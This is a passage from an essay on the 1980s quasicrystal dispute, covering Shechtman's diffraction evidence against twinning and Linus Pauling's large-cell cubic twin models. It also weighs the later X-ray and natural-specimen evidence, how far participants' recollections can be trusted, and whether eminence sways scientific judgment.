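The microscope allowed more direct tests, one of which was to narrow the beam. If twinning caused the fivefold symmetry, a beam narrower than a single twin would pass through only one crystal and the symmetry should vanish. Shechtman and his colleagues moved beams between 1.5 and 20 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) across the grain, and the pattern stayed the same everywhere.

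In another test they formed an image using only the electrons from one diffraction spot. In a twinned grain, only the twins responsible for that spot would light up. They tried several spots, and the whole grain lit up each time.

They also took images fine enough to show rows of atoms. The technique was already good at revealing the boundaries between very small twins, but they saw none. The rows were separated by long and short distances in the golden ratio, arranged in the order that the theory of quasicrystals requires. The images also showed pentagons of bright dots overlapping at larger and larger scales.

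Some images showed a mottled texture on a scale of about five nanometres, and other researchers took the patches for tiny crystals. Shechtman, Denis Gratias and Cahn thought uneven strain caused them. When they tilted the specimen gradually, the bright patches moved smoothly, whereas separate crystals should have flashed on and off. A field-ion microscope, which shows individual atoms on the tip of a fine needle, revealed many apparent breaks in the structure but no twin boundaries. Some damage was to be expected, because the ribbons had frozen abruptly and were full of strain.

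Supporters of the twinning explanation could still say that the twins were too small for the microscope to resolve. Shechtman and his colleagues replied that this would change the meaning of the word "twinning" and raise more questions than it answered. The sharpness of the diffraction spots was also a good argument against it. A crystal needs many repeated cells to give a sharp spot, and the widths of the X-ray peaks from these ribbons implied order over 10 to 30 nanometres. Twins of that size would have been easy to see, and twins of one or two nanometres would have given broad smudges.

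### Pauling's cubic crystals

Cahn had also considered early on that the alloy might be a single periodic crystal with a very large unit cell. He and his colleagues tried cells with edges up to 25 ångströms (2.5 nanometres) and found none that fitted. In *Nature* in October 1985, Pauling combined the two ideas, proposing that the grains were twins of cubic crystals, each with a very large unit cell.

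Pauling attributed the strange spacings to a large unit cell and the forbidden axes to twinning. The proposal was clever, and he had experience with such structures. Metallurgists already knew of alloys with more than a thousand atoms in the cell, and in the 1950s he had helped to work out the structure of a magnesium–zinc–aluminium crystal built from large icosahedral clusters. His new model also placed icosahedral clusters in each cell. These scatter most strongly in icosahedral directions, so the strong spots appear close to where Shechtman saw them, even though the cells stack in an ordinary cubic lattice.

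He published several versions:

| Year | Alloys | Edge of the cubic cell | Number of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Aluminium–manganese | 26.7 Å | 1,168 in the cell |
| 1987 | Aluminium–manganese and aluminium–copper–lithium | 23.4 Å | 820 in the cell |
| 1988 | Aluminium–copper–lithium and similar alloys | 25.7 Å | 1,012 in the cell |
| 1989 | Metallic compounds in general | Three kinds of cell | About 5,000 or about 1,350 in each cluster |
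| 1991 | Palladium–silicon–uranium | 56.2 Å | About 12,100 in the cell |
| 1991 | Three aluminium–copper–lithium alloys, two with magnesium | 58.3 to 58.5 Å | About 11,650 in the cell |

The table's entries concern different alloys, which can have different cells, so they do not show a single model growing with each refutation. A fair comparison is between models of the same material. For aluminium–manganese, Pauling reduced the cell from 1,168 atoms to 820. For aluminium–copper–lithium, he replaced the 820-atom cell of 1987 with one about fourteen times as large in 1991.

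The atom counts are less impressive than they look. Each cell has between 15 and 17 cubic ångströms per atom, which is normal for metals like these. Once Pauling had chosen the edge of the cell, the density of the alloy more or less fixed the number of atoms. He could then suggest how to arrange them. In Pauling (1991), *Analysis of pulsed-neutron powder diffraction patterns of the icosahedral quasicrystals*, the cell holds eight large complexes, each made of 13 clusters of 116 atoms, which comes to 12,064 atoms, not counting the small groups he put in the gaps.

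### Why powder patterns were too easy to match

Pauling's main evidence came from powders. A powder contains huge numbers of tiny grains that point in every direction, so their diffraction spots smear into rings. A powder pattern therefore records how far each spot lies from the centre but not its direction, and most of what was strange about Shechtman's photographs was in the directions of the spots.

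For a cubic crystal with cell edge $a$, the peaks in a powder pattern correspond to layers of atoms separated by

$$d = \frac{a}{\sqrt{h^2 + k^2 + l^2}}$$

where $h$, $k$ and $l$ are whole numbers. A large $a$ gives many more possible peaks. Pure aluminium, with a cell edge of 4.05 ångströms, has only two with $d$ greater than 2 ångströms. Pauling's cell of 1985 has 60 possible positions in the same range. His palladium alloy of 1991 has about 660.

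In 1985 the measured peaks were also broad. A strong peak near 2.1 ångströms is roughly 0.7 to 2 per cent wide when the order extends over 10 to 30 nanometres. In that region Pauling's first cell has a possible peak about every 0.9 per cent. Experimenters can locate the middle of a peak more precisely than its width, so the measurements still tested his model to some extent, but nearly any observed peak would have been close to one the model allowed. He could match a dozen or so observed peaks to a list of 60 possible ones and attribute the absence of the others to the way the atoms scatter.

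The quasicrystal side had the same problem. Cahn, Shechtman and Gratias admitted that six whole numbers and an irrational ratio can match any angle as closely as you like if the numbers are large enough. They suspected that an earlier labelling of the peaks by other supporters of quasicrystals included two such chance matches. They therefore used only the peaks that the theory predicts should be strong, which form a single sequence that depends on one adjustable length. The sequence has 11 positions in the range where Pauling's first cell allowed 60. In the published powder data, they found the peaks in order, with gaps only where a peak was very weak or aluminium's own peaks covered it.

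Neutron measurements on three aluminium–manganese alloys gave the same result. Every strong peak from the new phase matched the predicted sequence, with the single length set at about 6.5 ångströms. But the brightness of the peaks did not fit the simplest model, in which identical atoms sit at the corners of a three-dimensional Penrose tiling with edges of 4.6 ångströms. In 1986 the physicist Per Bak asked in the title of a paper where the atoms were, and nobody could yet fully answer him. So Pauling's opponents knew what kind of order the alloy had but could not fully describe how its atoms were arranged, while Pauling could fairly say that he had proposed a definite arrangement.

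### The one chance in 10,000

In 1985 Pauling wrote that there was only one chance in 10,000 that his unit cell was wrong. Cahn, who reports the figure, objects that Pauling based it on the powder data and ignored that his cell could not fit the single-crystal pattern the discoverers had already published.

Even for the powder data, the number can't mean what it appears to mean. A good match may be very unlikely to arise by chance from one cell chosen in advance, but it is more likely when a researcher can vary the size of the cell until the peaks fit. The odds have to allow for that, and for other explanations that fit equally well. One such explanation had fewer positions to choose from. Pauling himself replaced the cell fifteen months later.

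The single-crystal pattern was a harder test because it preserves directions. In a periodic crystal, the possible spots along any row are evenly spaced. If the cell is large, they are close together, and the distances of some from the pattern's center will be almost in the golden ratio. The fifth, eighth and thirteenth places give ratios of 1.600 and 1.625. With a larger cell, the thirteenth, twenty-first and thirty-fourth places can be used, which give 1.615 and 1.619. A big enough periodic cell can therefore match the spacing as closely as the measurements require. But the model must also account for why the places in between are empty or very faint, in every direction at once, and after overlaying the patterns of several twins, each of which might add spots where none are seen.

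Pauling later took up this challenge. In *So-called icosahedral and decagonal quasicrystals are twins of an 820-atom cubic crystal* (1987), he said that his new cell agreed with single-crystal X-ray patterns of the lithium alloy, with electron diffraction photographs and with high-resolution micrographs. In 1990 he published another paper on the micrograph evidence. He therefore did not rely on powder diffraction throughout, though he returned to it in 1991.

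A different sort of experiment tested Pauling's building blocks. His first model placed each manganese atom at the centre of an icosahedron of twelve aluminium atoms. Swartzendruber and Bennett (2015), in *Comment on 3D Penrose Tiling of the Icosahedral Quasicrystalline Phase*, recall two measurements they helped to make in the 1980s. One used gamma rays to probe the surroundings of iron atoms, which they assumed had taken the places of manganese atoms. It showed two kinds of site, both lopsided, whereas the centre of an icosahedron is highly symmetrical. The other used nuclear magnetic resonance and found that the new phase gave a different signal from Al₁₂Mn, an ordinary crystal in which every manganese atom sits inside an icosahedron of aluminium. These results were strong evidence against Pauling's building block, though they could not show whether the alloy's structure repeated.

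### The published replies

*Nature* printed four replies in 1986 under the heading "Pauling's model not universally accepted". Cahn, Gratias and Shechtman wrote one, and Alexander Berezin wrote another. The third was by Alan Mackay, who had predicted a tenfold pattern from Penrose's tiling. The fourth was by Peter Bancel, Paul Heiney, Peter Stephens and Alan Goldman, who had helped make the careful X-ray powder measurements of 1985.

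Stephens and Goldman published a rival to Levine and Steinhardt's theory that same year, the icosahedral glass model. In this model, clusters of atoms all point the same way but join at random, so their directions are ordered but their positions are not exactly ordered. Shechtman and his colleague Ilan Blech had suggested something similar at the start. The model explained the broad peaks rather well. These critics of Pauling disagreed with each other about what the alloy was but agreed that it was not a cubic twin. An outsider could reasonably give their agreement more weight than agreement among followers of a single leader.

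Heiney, Bancel and Paul Horn answered the 820-atom model in *Physical Review Letters* in 1987. In November 1989 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published Pauling's paper on three kinds of cubic crystal. Bancel, Heiney and colleagues, now including Steinhardt, replied in the same issue with *Comment on a paper by Linus Pauling* (1989). Anyone who followed these journals could read both sides.

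The exchange did not persuade Pauling, and it probably could not have settled the matter alone. Steinhardt's *'Quasicrystal' Investigation Is Mounting*, from about 1988, still described a "protracted debate". The aluminium–manganese ribbons were not very good specimens. Swartzendruber and Bennett, who firmly support Shechtman, concede that his first quasicrystals were imperfect and that the data could not rule out other explanations, including twinning. They are more cautious than Shechtman and his colleagues were in 1985. Microscopy had made ordinary twins very unlikely, but because of the strain and the broad peaks, more elaborate alternatives were still open to argument.

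### Better crystals

Many crystallographers also waited because they trusted X-rays more than electron microscopes, as X-rays measure positions more precisely. X-ray work on single crystals needed specimens a fraction of a millimetre across, but Shechtman recalls in *Quasi-Periodic Crystals* (2013) that his crystals were about a thousandth of a millimetre. He also says the International Union of Crystallography would not consider the idea until somebody produced X-ray patterns. He resented the delay, but the requirement was reasonable because, unlike Pauling's confidence, it specified a result that would change the sceptics' minds.

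The specimens came from Japan, where An-Pang Tsai, Akihisa Inoue and Tsuyoshi Masumoto made a stable icosahedral quasicrystal from aluminium, copper and iron in 1987. The aluminium–manganese phase turns into ordinary crystals when heated, so nobody could improve it by slow growth or long baking. A stable phase can form slowly, which gives the atoms time to settle into their proper places. Widom and Mihalkovič (2023), in *Quasicrystal structure prediction*, add that metallurgists had listed an aluminium–copper–iron phase of unknown structure in 1939, and that it was very likely this quasicrystal.

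*Metallography of Quasicrystals in Al-Alloys* (2025) reports that stable quasicrystals grow to between a few millimetres and a few centimetres and have flat faces visible without a microscope. Some are dodecahedra, with twelve pentagonal faces. A quasicrystal of holmium, magnesium and zinc has faces that are regular pentagons. People with no training could finally see the evidence for themselves, though they would still have needed an expert to explain why a twin could not have produced such a face.

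The best specimens of the new material also gave X-ray peaks less than 0.001° wide, close to the limit of the instruments. Prodan, Dušić Hren and colleagues (2017) accept this in *The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals*, although they prefer a twinning explanation. Peaks that sharp require almost perfect order over long distances, so the icosahedral glass could no longer explain them, and a periodic cell would have to match each peak position far more exactly than before.

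The most thorough test directed intense X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, at a single quasicrystal of aluminium, copper and iron. The physicist Simon Moss and his colleagues, who published the work in 1993, measured the brightness of about 1,200 peaks and could label every one with six whole numbers and a single icosahedral length. Luck might explain such a fit to a dozen broad powder peaks, but it was no longer a serious possibility with 1,200 sharp peaks from a single crystal, where the directions of the peaks also had to match.

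By then, the 1992 definition of a crystal was in place. It no longer required a repeating lattice, and it called crystals without one aperiodic crystals. The change is evidence of what specialists had come to believe, but a definition can't show where atoms are. Pauling could have accepted the new wording and still maintained that these alloys were cubic twins.

Bak's question took longer to answer. In 2000 Tsai and his colleagues found stable quasicrystals made of just two metals, cadmium with either ytterbium or calcium. These are less disordered than alloys of three metals, where different kinds of atoms can swap places. In 2007 a team that included Tsai published the structure of the cadmium–ytterbium quasicrystal, at a level of detail that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences compares to that of ordinary crystal structures.

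Periodic crystals with giant cells, of the kind Pauling described, do exist in many of the same alloys, and they sometimes form fivefold twins. Physicists call them approximants because they contain the same clusters of atoms as the quasicrystal but arrange them periodically. Their diffraction spots lie in regular rows, so a good diffraction pattern distinguishes them from quasicrystals. Both of Pauling's aluminium–manganese cells would qualify as approximants, but Cahn wrote in 2001 that, as far as he knew, nobody had found either.

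### Natural quasicrystals and the reasons for stability

In 2009 the mineralogist Luca Bindi, Steinhardt and two colleagues reported tiny grains of an icosahedral quasicrystal in a rock from the far east of Russia. The grains contained aluminium, copper and iron in nearly the same proportions as Tsai's alloy, and the rock later proved to be part of a meteorite. The find showed that quasicrystals can form outside a laboratory and survive for a very long time. It came fifteen years after Pauling's death and did not help settle the dispute with him.

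It was harder to explain why atoms would form such an arrangement. Eminent scientists had long assumed that the lowest-energy arrangement of atoms must be periodic, but nobody had proved it. Cahn reports that the mathematician Charles Radin found that, for almost any assumed force between the building blocks, the lowest-energy structure is quasiperiodic. This result doesn't explain why ordinary crystals are so common. Radin wondered whether they form only because atoms move too slowly to reach the lowest-energy arrangement, or whether the forces between real atoms are special in some way.

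A quasicrystal could be the stable form of a real alloy for either of two reasons. Its energy may be lower than that of any competing crystal. Or its energy may be slightly higher, but its atoms can shuffle between a great many almost equivalent arrangements. It would then be stable only above a certain temperature, because this disorder favours it when the metal is hot. A quasicrystal's energy is hard to calculate because the computer programs normally need a repeating cell, which a quasicrystal lacks. Widom and Mihalkovič describe the usual solution, which is to calculate the energies of larger and larger approximants. For aluminium, manganese and palladium, one of the structures predicted to be stable at low temperature is an approximant with 552 atoms in its cell.

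In 2025 Woohyeon Baek, Wenhao Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan calculated the energies of quasicrystals without using a repeating cell. They modelled separate fragments of increasing size. A fragment's surface energy is proportional to its surface area and its interior energy to its volume, so by comparing sizes they could separate the two and find the energy of a large piece. For two quasicrystals, zinc–scandium and cadmium–ytterbium, the interior had lower energy than the competing crystals, so these two do not need heat or disorder to be stable. Other quasicrystals may still need both.

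### Twinning again, 2015 to 2017

More than twenty years after Pauling's death, Albert Prodan and colleagues at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia revived the idea of twinning. They circulated a first version of their proposal in 2015 and published a full one in 2017. They consider Pauling's approach inadequate because no forces act between atoms over distances as large as his cells. They instead apply twinning to the smallest possible unit, a slanted box with edges of 4.35 ångströms. Twenty such boxes, each turned relative to its neighbours, fit together into a star, and flatter boxes fill the gaps between stars. Prodan and colleagues built a model of 1,603 atoms this way and calculated a diffraction pattern that agrees well with the measured ones.

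Swartzendruber and Bennett had already answered the 2015 version. They said the proposal, even if correct, would extend classical crystallography rather than confirm Pauling's cubic twins. If the boxes followed their own special order, experiments should detect that order, but none had. The model also did not explain the regular pentagonal faces on stable quasicrystals.

The disagreement is mostly about words. The two kinds of box are the same shapes that other physicists use as tiles for icosahedral quasicrystals, and Prodan and colleagues say their description is equivalent to the tiling. In an ordinary twin, each partner is a periodic crystal with many cells, and a boundary separates it from the next. If each partner is a single cell, as in this version, nothing in it repeats and there is no boundary to look for. Shechtman, Gratias and Cahn had warned in 1985 that "twinning" might survive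 by taking on a new meaning, as it does here.

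## Minutes, journals and memories of Pauling's opposition

Nearly all the evidence about Shechtman's rough treatment before Pauling joined the dispute in October 1985 comes from interviews that Shechtman gave decades later, many of them in the year of his Nobel Prize.

Those interviews need some care, because someone who sees his life as an example of a theory may remember best the parts that fit it. Soon after the 1984 paper, Shechtman received a copy of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn's book on how scientists replace one framework with another. Shtull-Trauring reports in *Clear as crystal*, a 2011 newspaper profile, that Shechtman told himself he had been through chapters one and two and knew what lay ahead.

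### The textbook and the group leader

In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Dan Shechtman* (2011), Shechtman says that his group leader came in smiling, put a book on X-ray diffraction on his desk and asked him to read it to see why his claim was impossible. Shechtman answered that he taught from the book and that his material was not in it. The group leader later came back, called him a disgrace to the group and told him to leave. Shechtman told much the same story in a 2017 interview with the American Physical Society (APS). But in *Quasi-Periodic Crystals* he attributes the textbook episode to "one colleague" and only the expulsion to the group leader. The time between the two visits also varies, from a day in the newspaper profile to a few days in the 2017 interview, and in Stockholm he said he could no longer remember.

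These are ordinary slips in memories about thirty years old, and the main events are the same in each account. It is less clear how much those events hurt Shechtman. He told Shtull-Trauring that he felt rejected, while in Stockholm later that year he said that it was "not nice" but not traumatic. He kept his office and laboratory, found another group leader, and reported to a different secretary.

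The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, did not treat Shechtman as a disgrace either. In NIST's *My Memories of John Cahn*, he recalls that in 1983 Cahn and the head of the laboratory, Robert Mehrabian, offered him a good permanent job, which he turned down to go home to Israel. *Tribute to the support groups in the quasicrystal discovery* (Hargittai, 2024) reports that Frank Biancaniello, the technician who made the alloys, worked nights and weekends on the project. But nobody believed Shechtman. Many of his colleagues could not use an electron microscope, so they couldn't check the result themselves, and he says they were not very interested in doing so.

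Cahn's part is harder to establish because the accounts conflict. Shechtman wrote in 2016 that Cahn was always encouraging and had challenged him to explain what the material showed. But Cahn told Hargittai in 1995 that his first answer had been "Don't bother me, Danny, this is clearly twinning". NIST's *The Nobel Moment* reconciles the two accounts by describing Cahn as changing his mind soon afterwards. However, Cahn also said that he first saw the data in the summer of 1984, and that if he had seen it in 1982 they would not have wasted two years.

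Cahn's version is probably closer to the truth, because it makes him look worse. It is also useful to anyone interested in judging, because he changed his mind in response to evidence, when Shechtman was no more famous than before. In 1982 Cahn heard a one-sentence description of a seemingly impossible result, gave the standard explanation and sent Shechtman away. He accepted the result as soon as he read the measurements in 1984.

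### The rejected paper and the review board

In the summer of 1984 Shechtman and Ilan Blech, his colleague at the Technion in Haifa, sent a paper to the *Journal of Applied Physics*. Shechtman has often said that the journal rejected it because it would not interest physicists. But in the letter that Hargittai quotes, the editor, Lester Guttman, wrote more gently that the paper would not reach the right audience through his journal, and that this was "not a comment on the technical quality of your work".

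Editors sometimes use such phrases to avoid an argument. The reviewer's report might have shown whether Guttman did, but according to Hargittai and Hargittai in *Quasicrystal Discovery*, it is missing, and Shechtman doesn't remember seeing one. Still, the decision was defensible. Cahn thought the paper was badly written. It went through the known phases of aluminium and manganese in the usual way and gave the new one half a paragraph, which Cahn took as an attempt to sneak it past the referee. Guttman's advice to try a metallurgy journal was also sound, since *Metallurgical Transactions* accepted nearly the same text. Nothing in his letter suggests that he was deferring to a famous scientist, or even that he thought fivefold symmetry was impossible.

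Hargittai and Hargittai think Shechtman caused some of the delay himself. He wanted a model to go with the data, and he admitted to Shtull-Trauring that he was afraid to publish alone in case the whole thing was nonsense.

The shorter paper that Cahn then helped to write first had to pass the Bureau's own review board. The board feared another polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists in the late 1960s but turned out to be impure water. The Bureau had published on it and been embarrassed. Board members asked local crystallographers to lecture them on why fivefold symmetry could not exist, held many meetings and could not agree. Cahn's division chief, an old friend, asked him why he would ruin a wonderful reputation by putting his name on such a paper. The board approved the paper in mid-October, and it appeared three weeks after the Bureau sent it off. This account comes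 from Cahn, who was not at the meetings, and no minutes are available to check it against.

Shtull-Trauring calls the addition of Cahn's name "a winning move", and NIST credits Cahn's public support with making crystallographers take notice immediately. His eminence helped Shechtman a year before Pauling's worked against him. Cahn's name was still a credibility cue, but a fairly good one, because he had started as a sceptic, had looked at the measurements, and stood to lose a good deal if they were wrong.

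### Replications within days

Shechtman knew that people would doubt him, so he made sure the paper explained exactly how to make the alloy. He told Riordon, in *Metallic Phase with Long-Range Orientational Order and No Translational Symmetry*, that scientists around the world telephoned within days of publication to say that they had made the alloy and saw what he had seen. This is his recollection, but such a fast response is believable because researchers sent the Bureau's quasicrystal group about 300 manuscripts in the first year. Riordon adds that the paper dominated an international conference on mathematical crystallography a few months after it appeared, and that by 1986 the first international meetings on quasicrystals were under way.

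Shechtman told Howes (2011) that there were few believers at first and many non-believers. Researchers who reproduced the ten spots had shown that he was neither careless nor dishonest, but they could still think the spots came from twinned crystals.

The rule against fivefold symmetry had also led people to dismiss such patterns for years without Pauling's influence. The physicist Shlomo Ben-Abraham told Shtull-Trauring that he knew of four documented cases from before Shechtman's discovery. In *Quasi-Periodic Crystals*, Shechtman describes one student who recognised that he had found something odd but hid it from his professor because he did not want to spend two more years on his degree.

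### Pauling in the journals

Oregon State University keeps Pauling's papers, and its Special Collections' *Publications* lists everything he published. Between October 1985 and July 1991 he produced about twenty pieces on quasicrystals. Thirteen appeared in 1988 and 1989, after Shechtman had shown X-ray patterns at the international crystallography congress in Perth in August 1987. Pauling thus argued most often when the evidence against him was already improving. In the same years he also wrote about vitamin C, superconductors, atomic nuclei and cold fusion.

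Ten of the twenty pieces appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the 1980s a member of the Academy could publish his own papers there without going through referees the editors chose, while an outsider needed a member to submit a paper for him. The editors could refuse a member's paper, but they seldom did. They had refused Pauling once, in 1972, over a paper on vitamin C and cancer, and the refusal was unusual enough that *Science* reported it.

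This privilege probably explains how he could publish a new version of his model every few months. It doesn't explain why he got a hearing at all, because he also published in *Nature*, *Physical Review Letters* and *Science*, where editors decided what to accept. Cahn, on the other side, had the same privilege as a member of the Academy since 1973, and in 1989 Pauling's critics answered him in the same issue of the *Proceedings*.

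Supporters of quasicrystals helped put Pauling's arguments in print, which suggests they didn't think those arguments endangered their side. In 1987 Steinhardt and a co-editor reprinted Pauling's articles from *Nature* and *Physical Review Letters* in a book of the main papers. Two years later Denis Gratias, who wrote the discovery paper with three others, co-edited a volume that included a 26-page chapter by Pauling.

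### The editor of Nature

John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, had lectured in theoretical physics before he became a journalist, so he was about as well equipped as an outsider could be to assess Pauling's proposal. In an October 1985 editorial on it, he relied on Pauling's standing as a crystallographer and called the match between Pauling's model and the intensities of the diffraction spots "clinching". He also passed on Pauling's request for better measurements.

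Maddox had more to go on than Pauling's fame. Intensities depend on where the atoms sit, so a match is real evidence. But only a specialist was likely to ask, unprompted, how easily such a large cell could fit the data. Maddox seems to have relied on Pauling's reputation instead of an answer to that question. That was not foolish, since few people alive had solved more structures, but it led him to use a much stronger word than the evidence justified.

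Maddox's request for measurements was the best part of the editorial, because it showed readers what might change the verdict and didn't depend on trusting anybody. He had called the case clinched, but he limited the damage by continuing to publish the other side. The four replies printed in *Nature* in 1986 soon put the objections in front of his own readers.

### The "quasi-scientists" remark

In this story, Pauling is now almost as famous for one sentence as for his models: "There is no such thing as quasicrystals, only quasi-scientists". Shechtman told Shtull-Trauring that he was present when Pauling attacked him before an audience of thousands at an American Chemical Society conference at Stanford. Shechtman gave the same place and audience size in *Quasi-Periodic Crystals*, and in both accounts Pauling first says that "Danny Shechtman is talking nonsense".

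He has not given a year, and other accounts are vaguer. NIST writes that Pauling "reportedly" said it at one point, while Technion's *The Nobel Laureate of Former Disgrace* writes that he "reportedly used to say" it. Academia Europaea's *Dan Shechtman* gives a longer version, beginning "Rest easy, my friends", without a date or place. Swartzendruber and Bennett quote the line from a 2013 newspaper interview with Shechtman.

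No report, recording or programme from the time has turned up to confirm the remark, though one may exist in a newspaper or in the society's archives. Eddington's jokes were printed in 1935 and 1936, but the main evidence for Pauling's joke is the memory of the man it was aimed at.

Pauling may well have said it. Shechtman says he heard it himself, the core of the sentence hardly changes between versions, and it is the kind of line people remember. Nothing in his account suggests a grudge. He said that Pauling was always cordial, that other scientists waited for them to fight over dinner but they never did, and that the two talked for hours about things they agreed on, such as vitamin C. The evidence is weaker for the exact words, the thousands of listeners and the claim that Pauling always spoke about quasicrystals at the society's conferences.

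The attacks frightened Shechtman at first. One of his daughters learned about Linus Pauling at school and came home asking whether he was the same man who was against her father, because if so, Pauling must be right. She was judging by reputation, which was reasonable for a schoolgirl. Later Shechtman began to enjoy the contest. He said in Nordic Life Science's *Dan Shechtman* that it had become Shechtman against Pauling, which put them on the same level.

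### Did Pauling ever relent?

Shechtman once travelled to Pauling's laboratory and lectured to him for an hour. He told Howes that at the end Pauling said, "Danny I don't know how you do that". Shechtman concluded that Pauling did not understand electron microscopy. That may be right, but Pauling could also have meant the remark as a compliment, or as a polite way of saying he did not trust the method. The two men kept writing to each other until Pauling died.

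Swartzendruber and Bennett think that Pauling was "almost convinced" by the end. They point to a letter in which he invited Shechtman to write a joint paper on quasiperiodic materials, with Shechtman's name first, and say that Pauling's failing health prevented it. In the fuller account Shechtman gave Shtull-Trauring, he replied that he would be delighted, but that Pauling must first agree that quasiperiodic crystals existed. Pauling answered that it was apparently too soon for a joint article, and died about a year later.

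That would put the exchange around 1993. In the autumn of that year Hargittai asked Pauling about quasicrystals by e-mail, and Pauling answered that he still thought they were twins of cubic crystals. He did not sound close to conceding. He added that it was "not surprising that these crystals exist", and that the first one discovered was the magnesium–zinc–aluminium compound he and his associates had reported in 1952.

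Pauling never gave up his explanation, but it is a little misleading to say that he denied quasicrystals existed. He accepted that the materials existed, and by 1993 he was using the name and even claiming some credit for them. Perhaps he imagined a joint paper that would combine Shechtman's crystals with his own twinning explanation. This is a guess, which the letters could settle if they survive.

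Shechtman says that opposition vanished when Pauling died. Hargittai says that many of Pauling's followers remained reluctant to accept the discovery, out of respect for his memory, until the Nobel Prize in 2011. Neither names any of these people. If Shechtman is right, the remaining opponents had very few arguments of their own, because Pauling's death did not change the diffraction evidence. But very few opponents may have been left by then. According to NIST, Pauling was the only prominent one by about 1991.

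### Did Pauling keep American crystallographers away?

The most serious charge against Pauling comes from Cahn, who wrote in 2001 that crystallographers in the United States avoided quasicrystals "to a large extent because of Pauling's influence". He thought they had missed an opportunity, since an expert could have built a reputation by either debunking the discovery or developing it. He named one notable exception, E. Prince, who showed in 1987 that tilings with fivefold symmetry give sharp diffraction spots.

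Cahn knew the field as well as anyone, but he was one of Pauling's opponents and gave no count of papers or people. Thirteen years later, he instead attributed the same absence to adherence to a false paradigm, the textbook rule about which symmetries a solid could have. He gave this explanation in the summary of Cahn (2014), in *A celebration of the pioneering work on quasicrystals in France*, which does not mention Pauling.

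The two explanations can both be true, because a rule is easier to keep believing when the most famous chemist in the country defends it. The comparison with other countries gives some support to the view that Pauling's influence mattered. French and Japanese crystallographers had grown up with the same rule, yet they joined the work on quasicrystals. But France had other advantages. In 1985 a meeting there to plan work on quasicrystals coincided with another on crystallography in higher dimensions, which supplied the mathematics needed to describe quasicrystals. Cahn thought this coincidence helped make France a major player in the field. Some American crystallographers, like colleagues elsewhere, may simply have been waiting for X-ray evidence.

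Pauling did not stop other American scientists from working on quasicrystals, whatever effect he had on crystallographers. Steinhardt was at the University of Pennsylvania when he and Levine published their theory, and most of the critics who answered Pauling in print worked in the United States. The Cornell physicist David Mermin spent a decade classifying crystals that do not repeat. The American Physical Society gave Shechtman its International Award for New Materials in 1987, and he told Riordon that he gave a hundred lectures around the world in the four years after the discovery was published. About four years after publication, Steinhardt could count more than a hundred other alloys with icosahedral symmetry. By 2001, Cahn estimated that the literature had reached about 10,000 papers.

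If Pauling's reputation kept people out of quasicrystal research, it was mainly those who shared his training. Physicists had less reason to care what a great structural chemist thought, and they had their own theory to work on. Comparing American crystallographers' share of papers on quasicrystals with their share on other new materials would test Cahn's claim much better than anyone's impressions.

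Shechtman worried that the dispute would delay his promotion at the Technion. He says that professors in his department opposed him each time he came up for promotion, but he was promoted each time. In a speech at the award ceremony, quoted by Hargittai and Hargittai, Sven Lidin, a member of the Nobel committee for chemistry, sensibly distinguished the disbelief, which he called healthy, from the ridicule, which he called deeply unfair. The physicist Ron Lifshitz goes further and thinks that Pauling's fight was good for science. It did give experimenters definite models to test, though they would have wanted larger crystals and X-ray patterns anyway.

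The two disputes compare as follows.

| | Eddington and Chandrasekhar | Pauling and Shechtman |
|---|---|---|
| Who faced the critic | A 24-year-old on a temporary fellowship, whose allies were little known to astronomers | An established researcher of 44 with three co-authors, one of them eminent |
| Did the critic offer a testable rival? | In principle: his pressure rule implied larger stars, but telescopes could not measure the difference | Yes: cubic crystals with cells of a stated size, which laboratories could test at once |
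| Could the target reply? | Not at the London meeting, nor (as he remembered it) to Eddington's attack in Paris; in print within months | Yes, in *Nature*, within months, and in person; allies replied in other journals |
| What experts said privately | Bohr, Rosenfeld and Pauli agreed with Chandrasekhar; Fowler told him Eddington was wrong | Before publication, most suspected twins, and the Bureau's review board split |
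| What experts said publicly | Møller, Peierls and Rosenfeld supported him in 1935 and 1936; Dirac did so in 1942 | Four replies in 1986 rejected Pauling's model; US crystallographers mostly stayed out, according to Cahn |
| What settled it | Physics already tested in the laboratory, then good measurements of white dwarfs decades later | Stable crystals large enough for X-rays, from 1987 |
| How long it took | Months for leading physicists, a few years for several astronomers; some doubts lasted into the 1950s | About three years to win over many crystallographers, eight to a new definition of a crystal; Pauling never agreed |
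| Documented harm | Public ridicule; Chandrasekhar stopped publishing on white dwarfs, according to his biographer; perhaps a few years' delay in the study of collapsing stars | Before Pauling: ridicule, a forced change of group and a slow route into print. After: public attacks (as Shechtman remembered them), opposition to promotions he still received, and an unmeasured loss of US crystallographers |

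## Studies of how much eminence sways scientists in general

Historians and journalists retell the quarrels over white dwarfs and quasicrystals because the less famous scientist was right. If Eddington had been right, hardly anyone would know of his speech of January 1935. Cases chosen this way show that an eminent scientist can mislead people, but not how often this happens.

### The disputes nobody remembers

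An example with invented numbers illustrates how bad the problem can be. Suppose scientists put forward 1,000 surprising claims, of which 100 are true, and a leading expert gives an opinion on each. The expert opposes 810 of the 900 false claims and 10 of the 100 true ones, and so is right in 810 of 820 disputes, or almost 99 per cent. But few people write books about false claims that an expert correctly dismissed. If only the 10 true claims the expert opposed get books, someone who learns about science from them will find the expert wrong every time.

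To get a fair sample, researchers would have to choose the disputes without knowing how they ended. They could go through fifty years of a scientific society's minutes, list every time a senior member rejected a junior colleague's result, and then find out who was right. The list would have to include disputes in which the junior scientist gave up, although these leave the fewest traces. It would also need similar objections from unknown scientists. Otherwise, if audiences usually sided with the senior member, researchers couldn't tell whether the senior member's reputation or argument had persuaded them.

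No such sample of disputes seems to exist. The nearest substitute is peer review, in which journals and conferences ask other scientists to judge papers before accepting them. There are thousands of decisions to study, and experimenters can hide or change the names on a paper without changing its content. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found no strong link between a paper's novelty and what reviewers recommended. This suggests that reviewers don't generally dislike new ideas, so stories like Shechtman's may not be typical. However, probably few of those papers contradicted a textbook as directly as Shechtman's did.

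### The same paper under different names

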